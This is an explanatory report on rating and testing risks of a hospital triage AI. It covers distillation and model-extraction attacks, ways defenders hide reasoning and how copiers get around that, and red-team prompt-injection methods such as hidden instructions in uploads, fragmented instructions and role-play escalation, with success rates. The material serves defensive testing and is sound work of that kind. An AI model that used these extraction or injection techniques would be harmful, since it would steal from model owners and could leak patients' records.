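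Laboratories describe theft as a safety problem mainly because people could misuse an unprotected copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. If the copier publishes the copied model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. This argument is strongest for abilities that no freely available model has, because theft adds little harm when a criminal could already download a model that does the same job.

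An owner that rates only its own loss has the least reason to protect a model whose theft would mostly hurt other people. The gap between the owner's loss and the harm to others is greatest for a dangerous model that earns little money. For example, a laboratory might lose almost no revenue if someone stole an unreleased research model that has no customers.

### Early research on copying through queries

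Researchers first copied much simpler models. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models that customers had trained on services run by Amazon and BigML. Their method for one common type, logistic regression, is ordinary algebra. Such a model gives a case with measurements x a probability p, where

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The weights w and the constant b are unknown. Each query that returns a probability gives the thief one equation. A model with 20 measurements has 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal it completely. If the service returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", the thief needs many more queries.

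Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a large language model this way. Carlini and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovering the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its weights. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then trained a model called Alpaca on them. Alpaca seemed very similar to the OpenAI model. But later that year, Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such copies mostly picked up the original's style. Human raters liked their answers, but the copies improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover.

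At that time, a low impact rating for extraction was fairly easy to defend. Since then, laboratories have trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These chains make better training material than answers alone, because a student model can learn the steps as well as the result.

### The copying disputes of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once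 and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the loss. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response. A few thousand exchanges like these could be worth more to a developer than many more routine coding requests.

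Later figures were larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

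At its peak, the Alibaba traffic reached almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of up to about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. No ordinary user works at that rate. For this reason, the US agencies advise companies to compare each account's usage with its type of subscription and to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

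The agencies' September advisory named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they have taken billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies believe copying is the core of these companies' development strategy and has greatly shortened the time they need to build a leading model.

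Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. These errors don't refute the accusation, which rests on several companies' records, but they are a reason to be cautious about the claim that copying is the core of the strategy.

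Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian says that companies throughout the industry use distillation and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". A memo from Fudan University points out that Anthropic's February announcement also defended US export controls on AI chips.

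Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, which laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms. A rival's copy takes the same customers whether or not a court would call it theft, so the legal question has a limited effect on the risk rating. The law does affect how much the owner can recover afterwards.

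Governments have started to respond. On 23 April, the White House science office issued a memorandum describing deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China (CNAS, 2026). CNAS, a Washington think tank, fears that China will lock in the gains from each generation of US models just as AI begins to speed up AI research. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models.

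### How well defences against copying work

Banning accounts does little by itself to stop model theft. Just Security reports that after Anthropic banned the fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. Laboratories have therefore begun to make their models' answers less useful to anyone trying to copy the models, mainly by hiding the full reasoning.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut harvested data by 90 to 99%, measured by the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extract (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI reported a larger drop in November. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra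 (O’Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026).

These figures measure how much reasoning leaks, but a rival may not need all of it. OpenAI found that student models learned coding and defensive security better from exact reasoning than from summaries. But defences are usually tested by measuring the student straight after distillation, and Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. A real copier would go on to train the student with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. After this extra training, students that had learned from easily obtained data improved their reasoning as much as students that had learned from full hidden traces, which take more sophisticated attacks to extract.

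Both results may be right, since OpenAI gave its student models only light reinforcement learning and tested them on particular skills. The later stage matters more for a rating because it is closer to what a rival would sell. An owner that has cut extraction by 99% may not have cut its loss by as much.

Some copiers also bypass the owner's defences by buying conversations that other people have already had with the model, as Martindale describes. This is hard to stop because the copier never sends a query. The hospital is less at risk, because its partner clinics can't lawfully sell patients' messages.

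Defences against model theft can also do harm. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy, but O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent goes wrong. If the hospital hid the triage assistant's reasons from partner clinics, nurses would find it harder to spot mistakes. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. That would be even more dangerous in a hospital, because a suspected clinic may also be treating real patients, and altered advice could kill one of them. The hospital should instead openly cut off or slow down a suspicious clinic's access.

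### The case for a low rating

Many organisations that use AI have no model worth stealing. OWASP distinguishes organisations that use a model hosted by a supplier from those that run someone else's model themselves and those that train or adapt one. A travel agency whose chatbot relies on a hosted model has prompts, customer data and passwords to protect, but the weights belong to its supplier. If it ran a freely downloadable model instead, a thief would gain nothing by taking the file. A low impact rating for model theft is correct in both cases, and the agency would do better to spend its time on leaks and wrong advice.

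Fine-tuning complicates this, because the supplier and the customer share responsibility. The triage assistant's value lies mostly in what the hospital added to the general model. OWASP recommends recording who is responsible for each component, so the hospital could rate the harm from theft as low for the base model and high for its own additions.

Even a valuable model loses its value quickly. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the leading closed ones. Once an open model matches a closed one, customers can switch to it whether or not the closed model was stolen, so a theft costs the owner only the sales it would have made before then.

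This argument is partly circular for a leading laboratory. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they have copied, and several of those laboratories publish their weights. If Anthropic is right, the lead is short partly because of copying, so the short lead can't show that copying does little damage. The argument isn't circular for the hospital, because a single copy of its triage model won't change how fast open models improve.

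Some of an owner's advantage also lies outside the model. Semafor reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, doubts that Chinese models will undercut the company on price, because "everything is running on the same hardware", and sees OpenAI's chips and data centres as its protection. A rival with a perfect copy would still have to pay to run it. The hospital also has clinical staff, contracts and a reputation that a copier would lack. Brockman has a commercial interest in making this argument, but any large model costs money to run. Running costs don't protect against misuse, though, because a criminal group doesn't need to serve millions of customers cheaply.

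### Pricing the theft of the triage assistant

The hospital's $12 million loss comes from a simple calculation. The hospital expects to stay six months ahead of competing services, and it estimates that this lead is worth $2 million a month. More generally:

loss = monthly value of the lead × months of lead remaining × share of that value lost

The $12 million figure is based on the assumptions that a copy appears at the start of the lead and wipes out the lead's whole value. The table relaxes these assumptions but keeps the rate at 0.08 thefts a year.

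| Assumption | Loss | Score on the hospital's matrix | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy appears at once and ends a six-month lead | $12 million | 2×5 = 10 | $0.96 million |
| The copy takes two months to make | $8 million | 2×4 = 8 | $0.64 million |
| It takes two months and removes half the lead's value | $4 million | 2×4 = 8 | $0.32 million |
| A copy appears at once, but an open model catches up in one month | $2 million | 2×4 = 8 | $0.16 million |

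If an open model catches up after one month, the expected loss from theft falls by five-sixths, but the matrix score falls only from 10 to 8 and stays in the medium band. The expected loss is then lower than for outages ($0.24 million) and about the same as for tampering with the guidelines ($0.15 million). If the copy also took two months to make, the hospital would lose no revenue.

The length of the lead over open models therefore matters more here than most details of the attack, and the hospital can track it. Staff could test each new open model on a fixed set of triage cases and shorten the estimated lead when one comes close. They would have to repeat the test every month or two, because a six-month lead could end between yearly reviews.

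These figures leave out harm to patients. Suppose a thief sells the copy to clinics that handle a total of 20,000 visits a year. Because the copy learned mostly from routine cases, twice a year it tells an emergency patient to wait, whereas the original would do so 0.5 times a year. At $8 million each, the additional 1.5 failures cost $12 million a year, and patients bear almost all of it. If the clinics would otherwise have had no assistant, the copy should be compared with their nurses working alone, and it might do less harm than estimated here or even some good.

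Adding that $12 million to the $2 million in lost revenue brings the loss to $14 million. The matrix score goes back up to 10, and the expected loss rises to $1.12 million a year, which puts theft above leaks of patient records ($1.0 million). The hospital should record the two amounts separately, because a new open model reduces the lost revenue but doesn't protect patients whose clinic has already bought the copy.

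## How ratings decide what to test first

Once the hospital has rated its six risks, its staff use the ratings to plan their tests. For each risk, they choose a test, a pass mark, a depth (how many cases to try, and how often to repeat them) and a place in the test order. Software testers call this risk-based testing, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the international standard on software testing, uses the same approach. The staff don't have to test the risks in order of their ratings, because tests differ in what they cost and in how likely they are to find a fault that engineers can fix.

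### Matching tests to harms

OWASP's AI Testing Guide lists 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Version 1 came out in November 2025, according to Kumar's *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*. OWASP groups the tests by the part of the system they examine, so an assessor who has rated kinds of harm has to match each kind to the relevant tests. The table shows one way to do this. Its last two columns are examples for the triage assistant and don't come from OWASP.

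| Kind of harm | OWASP's tests | Test of the triage assistant | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leak | Upload documents with hidden instructions and watch what the assistant sends | No patient record goes out in any run |
| Integrity | Poisoned training sets, runtime model poisoning | Alter a guideline page in a test copy and compare the advice | Staff get an alert before any patient gets altered advice |
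| Availability | Resource exhaustion | Send costly requests to a test copy until it slows down | Ordinary patients still get an answer within ten seconds |
| Safety | Hallucinations, unsafe outputs | Submit emergency cases that clinicians have already judged | The assistant tells nobody to wait in 3,000 emergencies |
| Fairness | Content bias, dataset diversity and coverage | Submit the same symptoms in several languages | Fewer than 1% of urgent cases placed too low in every language |
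| Model theft | Model extraction, development-time model theft | Train a copy on as many answers as one clinic can collect | The copy does no better than a free model |

A thief could copy the triage model through queries or take its files from a developer's computer, so the hospital needs to test for both. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* tests for copying by simulating the theft and measuring how much of the model's ability the copy reproduces. It also checks that the defences don't hamper legitimate users, for example through a query limit that turns away a busy clinic's patients. For leaks of training data, Kumar describes canary tokens, unique made-up strings that the owner plants in the data. If the model repeats one, it has memorised training material.

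OWASP's *AI security testing* advises sending each attack along the route it would take in real use, through the same filters and with the same permissions. Testers of the triage assistant would submit a file through the patients' own upload page instead of pasting its text into the model. To test the guidelines, they would edit a page using only the access an outsider could realistically get. They would first check whether the assistant retrieves the altered page, then whether its advice changes, so they know whether to fix the search or the model. OWASP also advises querying the search directly, without the model. If the search returns another patient's record, the test fails even if the model does not reveal it.

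Microsoft's red team recommends starting from the harm a system could do where people use it, then looking for attacks that would cause that harm (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The team skips attacks that depend on abilities the system lacks. For instance, a model that can't decode scrambled text can't obey instructions hidden in it. This applies the reasoning behind OWASP's screening questions for threats one step later.

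### Setting the pass mark

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published the fullest advice on pass marks, drawing on a pilot with more than 30 companies. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) tells organisations to set the pass mark before they test, so that nobody can change it to suit the results. For known harms that are severe or irreversible, IMDA recommends allowing no failures. A supplier could likewise refuse to release an agent while any of its flaws has a critical AIVSS score.

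When there is no absolute standard, IMDA suggests comparing the system with the people who used to do the work, competing products, its own previous version, or the model it was built on. The last comparison matters for the triage assistant because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The hospital could run the same emergency cases through the supplier's original model and reject the fine-tuned one if it did worse.

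A single percentage can hide serious failures. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot tested on all of them could pass with 80 unsafe answers. For this reason, Litmus's developers investigate any failure on a high-stakes subject, whatever the overall score. IMDA similarly notes that when an application is 99% accurate, the remaining 1% may be the dangerous cases.

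IMDA lets teams change a pass mark after testing if they document the evidence. They might relax it because a later safeguard catches the failures, or tighten it because the failures were worse than expected. This is sensible, but it partly allows what the rule about setting marks beforehand was meant to prevent, so someone outside the project should probably approve any relaxation.

For attacks, OWASP does consider likelihood, so a system fails the test if the owner can't accept the harm given how likely an attacker is to try that input. Testers should assume that attackers know every published attack, so the likelihood is high wherever outsiders can reach the input directly, as they can with the assistant's uploads. For the guideline pages, the likelihood depends on whether someone could alter one unnoticed. OWASP also says testers shouldn't dismiss a high-impact result just because they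 saw it only once or twice.

### Spending a limited budget

The hospital has $100,000 for tests. It can estimate what each test is worth in the first year:

value of a test = expected loss a year × chance that the test finds a fixable fault × share of the loss that the fix removes

The table applies this to the expected losses from before, with invented figures for the rest.

| Kind of harm | Expected loss | Chance of finding a fixable fault | Share of loss removed | Value of test | Cost of test | Value per dollar |
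|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | $4.0 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | $600,000 | $200,000 | 3.0 |
| Fairness | $2.7 million | 0.6 | 0.7 | $1,134,000 | $50,000 | 22.7 |
| Confidentiality | $1.0 million | 0.8 | 0.6 | $480,000 | $40,000 | 12.0 |
| Model theft | $0.96 million | 0.5 | 0.4 | $192,000 | $60,000 | 3.2 |
| Availability | $0.24 million | 0.7 | 0.8 | $134,000 | $10,000 | 13.4 |
| Integrity | $0.15 million | 0.4 | 0.5 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 1.0 |

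The best set of tests for the $100,000 budget is fairness, confidentiality and availability, which together cost exactly that much and are worth about $1.75 million. Safety has the largest expected loss, but its test costs twice the budget and has only a 30% chance of finding something to fix. Safety would still be left out if the budget doubled to $200,000, because the hospital could run the other five tests for $190,000 and gain $1.97 million, compared with $600,000 from the safety test alone. The best set doesn't include safety until the budget reaches $290,000.

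Availability ranks fifth by expected loss, but its test has the second-best value per dollar because flooding a test copy with requests is cheap and the repair works well. Choosing tests in order of value per dollar can give a poor result when the money left over won't cover the next test. A hospital with $90,000 that chose tests in that order would buy fairness and availability, be unable to afford confidentiality, and spend its last $30,000 on integrity, for a total value of $1.30 million. Fairness and confidentiality together also cost $90,000 but are worth $1.61 million. With only six tests, the hospital can easily compare every combination it can afford.

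All these inputs are guesses, but the choice is fairly stable. If any one of the three chosen tests were worth only a tenth of its estimate and the other figures held, the same set would still come first. This is partly because the theft test happens to cost too much to fit in the budget alongside the fairness test.

The formula omits the cost of the repair, which could be large for fairness if the hospital has to collect new training data in several languages. It also assigns no value to a test that finds a fault nobody can fix, although such a result might persuade the hospital not to launch. Some repairs don't need a test to justify them. If the hospital already knows that the assistant accepts unlimited requests, it can set a limit today and spend the $10,000 checking that the limit works.

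### What a severity-first assessor would object to

The chosen plan does not test for the assistant's own mistakes or for altered guidelines, the two failures most likely to kill a patient. An assessor who puts the gravest harms first would find this unacceptable, believing that no number of prevented outages makes up for a death. This assessor would make the safety test a condition of using the system, and would say that the hospital should find another $200,000 or have nurses check every decision until it has the money.

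The hospital's figures partly support the objection. The safety test returns three times its cost within a year, so anyone who accepts the estimates should want to pay for it. Running every test except integrity would cost $360,000 and be worth $2.54 million. The two views lead to different decisions only if the hospital can't raise the money. In that case, one assessor would delay the launch, and the other would run the three affordable tests and continue.

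They may also disagree about the $8 million that the hospital assigns to each safety failure. With a budget of $200,000, the safety test would be a better choice than the other five only if the hospital assigned more than about $26 million to each failure. A severity-first assessor would reply that the order of testing shouldn't depend on such a number.

A smaller safety test might not fully satisfy either side, but it would be better than none. If a clinician can write and check an emergency case for $60, the hospital could drop the $10,000 availability test and spend $9,000 on 150 cases. That would catch an assistant that often misses heart attacks, but it would show little about one that rarely misses them.

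### How many cases a test needs

The chance of getting n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true failure rate and the cases are independent. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need enough clean cases to bring this chance down to 5%. For a rate of 0.1%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So they need about 3,000 cases without a failure. For a low failure rate p, 3 ÷ p is a good approximation of the number of cases needed, which gives 30,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

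If 500 of the assistant's 20,000 patients a year are emergencies, its 0.5 safety failures a year amount to 0.1% of emergencies. The table shows what tests of different sizes would establish if they found no failures.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Missed emergencies a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 29 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 10 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7 |
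| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

At $60 a case, 3,000 cases cost $180,000, which is most of the safety test's price. The 150-case version could find no missed emergencies even if the assistant missed nearly ten a year, about 20 times the hospital's estimate.

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size are good at finding common faults but too small to show that a serious failure almost never happens, so a team that requires zero failures to pass should also report how many cases it tried. IMDA accepts that a system can pass such a test and still fail in rare cases.

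If one case fails, the hospital would need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim about a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, 3,000 cases would include at least one failure 95% of the time, but the hospital put the chance of finding a fixable fault at only 30%. That chance is lower because one wrong answer among thousands may not reveal its cause. Engineers need to see a pattern, such as the assistant missing heart attacks in patients who report nausea but no chest pain.

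The arithmetic also holds only if the cases differ from one another and resemble the patients who actually write in. Rewording 30 cases a hundred times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent ones. Running one case many times measures how much the model's answers vary. IMDA recommends some repetition for that purpose and looks at the worst run as well as the average. Teams that can't repeat everything can run the full set once and repeat only the borderline cases.

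None of this applies to attacks, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random and will keep using whichever one works. Even if 3,000 test injections fail, a different one may succeed.

### Rating again after repairs

After a repair, the team tests again and revises the rating. In the chatbot study by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, the rating for prompt injection fell from 20 to 10 after repairs cut the attacks' success rate from 80% to 15%. The study used Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model, with ten prompts in each of five categories, each run three times.

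| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Splitting an instruction into fragments | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulating the context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Instructions in retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |

Each category had only 30 runs, so figures such as 15% and 85% must have been rounded. The overall 15% is also uncertain. If all 150 runs were independent, the true rate for attacks like these would probably lie between 10% and 22%. But three runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results, and treating the study as 50 separate trials widens the range to roughly 8% to 27%. Two reviewers judged every response and counted an attack as successful even if the chatbot only strayed outside its intended subject, so some of the successes may have been harmless.

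Repeated attempts also reduce the benefit of the repairs. If each independent attempt has a 15% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Before the repairs, when each attempt had an 80% chance, reaching 96% took only two attempts. Needing ten times as many attempts will deter casual attackers, but not somebody who wants medical records. If the hospital blocked an account after three suspicious uploads, the attacker's overall chance would fall to 39%. Adding that limit might help more than another round of changes to the prompt.

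This makes the drop in likelihood from 4 to 2 look too large. Each level on the hospital's matrix covers a tenfold range, so a fall from 80% to 15% could lower the likelihood by one level at most. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the rate for the leak of records would drop from 0.2 to about 0.04 a year, which would lower its likelihood by one level and its score from 12 to 8. But if attackers made more attempts in response, the rate might hardly change.

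A fair second test would include new attacks. Repeating the original prompts shows only that the repair works against those prompts, and an attacker who learns of the repair will write others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this and broke most of the 12 defences they studied. OWASP has testers vary the wording, encoding and format of their attacks, and test long conversations separately from single messages, because a model that refuses a request at first may comply several turns later.

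Repairs can also cause new failures. IMDA advises rerunning the full set of tests after any change to a system's standing instructions, since fixing one kind of failure may bring back another. A stricter filter on the assistant's uploads could reduce leaks but worsen fairness by blocking letters from foreign doctors more often than other letters. If the hospital repeated only the confidentiality test, it would record the improvement and miss the unfairness.

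Successful repairs also change the order of testing. If all three tests found faults and the fixes worked as estimated, the yearly expected loss would fall to $810,000 for fairness, $400,000 for confidentiality and $48,000 for availability. Safety would then account for 63% of the remaining total, up from 44%. This is a good reason to spend next year's money on the safety test, and assessors who rank by expected loss and those who put severity first could both accept it.

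### Looking for risks that nobody listed

A risk that nobody has listed has no rating, so it never enters the testing queue. For example, nurses might stop checking on people in the waiting room because the assistant has already ranked them. A patient could then deteriorate unnoticed even though the assistant had judged the case correctly on arrival. None of the hospital's six rows covers this risk, and testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal it.

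Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teams focus too narrowly on the model. Red teaming began in military war games as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and they want to restore that purpose. They divide an AI project into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and give questions for each. At the first stage, reviewers ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. Lawyers and managers can take part alongside engineers. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that most testing is in English. Such testing would largely miss the hospital's fairness problem.

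A developer's own list of harms can be a source of blind spots. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, review complaints that in-house teams are too uniform and favour the developer's categories over those that users would choose. They describe three public exercises meant to correct this:

- A US exercise with NIST enrolled 457 adults, who tried to make three models give harmful food advice, nonsensical travel plans or plot spoilers.
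- At a security conference in October 2024, a team drawn from the 30 top scorers in that exercise tested office software that used generative AI.
- In Singapore, IMDA and partner institutes had specialists from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in their own languages.

The Singapore exercise found that biased answers were not uncommon in everyday use, without any attack. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in answers to questions about caring for others. Testers who only try to break a system could miss this bias, and so could an English-language test set. The US exercise supports the method less strongly because its scenarios were mostly low-stakes. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that other countries should adopt the model, but some of them organised these events.

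IMDA separates targeted red teaming, which works through listed risks, from open-ended red teaming, which has no set objectives. A targeted test of the triage assistant calls for emergency doctors, while an open-ended one would benefit from a mix of patients, nurses, interpreters and hackers. Microsoft puts red teaming first, to identify harms that other staff then measure and manage. Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which scores a system on a fixed set of known problems. Harms found through open-ended red teaming one year can be added to the next year's risk register and test cases.

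Open-ended testing uses money that could pay for a planned test. If the hospital gave up the availability test to fund $10,000 of open-ended testing, it would lose an expected $134,000. To match that, the open-ended testing would need, for example, a 10% chance of finding an unlisted fault whose repair saved $1.34 million a year. Nobody can estimate that chance well, because it concerns risks that no one has thought of. A fixed reserve of perhaps a tenth of the budget is reasonable, with a larger share for a new kind of system and a smaller one for a later version of a familiar product.

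Besides exploring freely, a team can give every listed risk at least a small test. IMDA recommends this as basic hygiene, even for risks that look immaterial. OWASP has testers decide the minimum coverage in advance and report any untested category as a finding. Under that rule, the hospital would record safety, model theft and integrity as untested, so its board couldn't assume those areas had passed just because no problems were reported.

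### Do red teams test for realistic attacks?

A ranked test plan assumes that testers will imitate the attackers on whom the ranking was based. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) find in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams seldom do this. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the older practice of network red teaming. None of the AI papers reported planning with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for weak points or analysing vulnerabilities. All of them reported attacking an AI component, which none of the network papers did.

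The review covers published papers, and company red teams may well model threats without writing about it. But Sinha and colleagues give persuasive examples. Some researchers work to raise a jailbreak's success rate by a few points without asking whether the attacker could find the same information through a web search. Others concentrate on the model when an ordinary software flaw would give the attacker what they want with less effort.

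One way to choose what to test first is to write down who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have, and then test the most serious vulnerabilities they are likely to exploit. For the triage assistant, one attacker might be a partner clinic that has a valid contract and a daily query limit but wants to stop paying. Testers would then try to train a copy of the assistant within that limit. Another might be a former employee who can still edit guideline pages, in which case testers would try old passwords before writing any attack prompts.

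Some specialists reject the comparison with network security because they think AI differs enough from other software to need its own procedures. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction and take the easiest path. This seems right for theft and leaks, but it applies less well to unfair treatment and wrong advice, where there may be no attacker to model and testers need a realistic sample of patients instead.

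In an earlier, harsher survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues similarly call red teaming a performance unless someone tracks and ranks the findings, repairs the faults and verifies the repairs. A hospital that ran all six tests but repaired nothing would spend $390,000 without reducing its $9 million expected loss.

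These criticisms come from experience and from reading other people's papers. None of these papers compares ranked testing with open exploration on the same system to see which finds more serious faults for the same money. The closest comparison is a single case that IMDA reports. The British company Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer fact-checking service on WhatsApp, first with public attack collections and then with 386 prompts written for that service. IMDA says the public collections gave broad coverage but the tailored prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. It doesn't report how many faults each set found, and the testers used the tailored prompts second, when they already knew how the service had responded to the public ones.

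A proper trial of risk ratings would be simple to design. Two teams of similar skill would get the same budget and separate copies of one system, but only one team would see the ratings. Independent judges would rate the faults without knowing which team had found them. The organisers would then record what went wrong in real use over the following year, so that any fault both teams missed would count against both.
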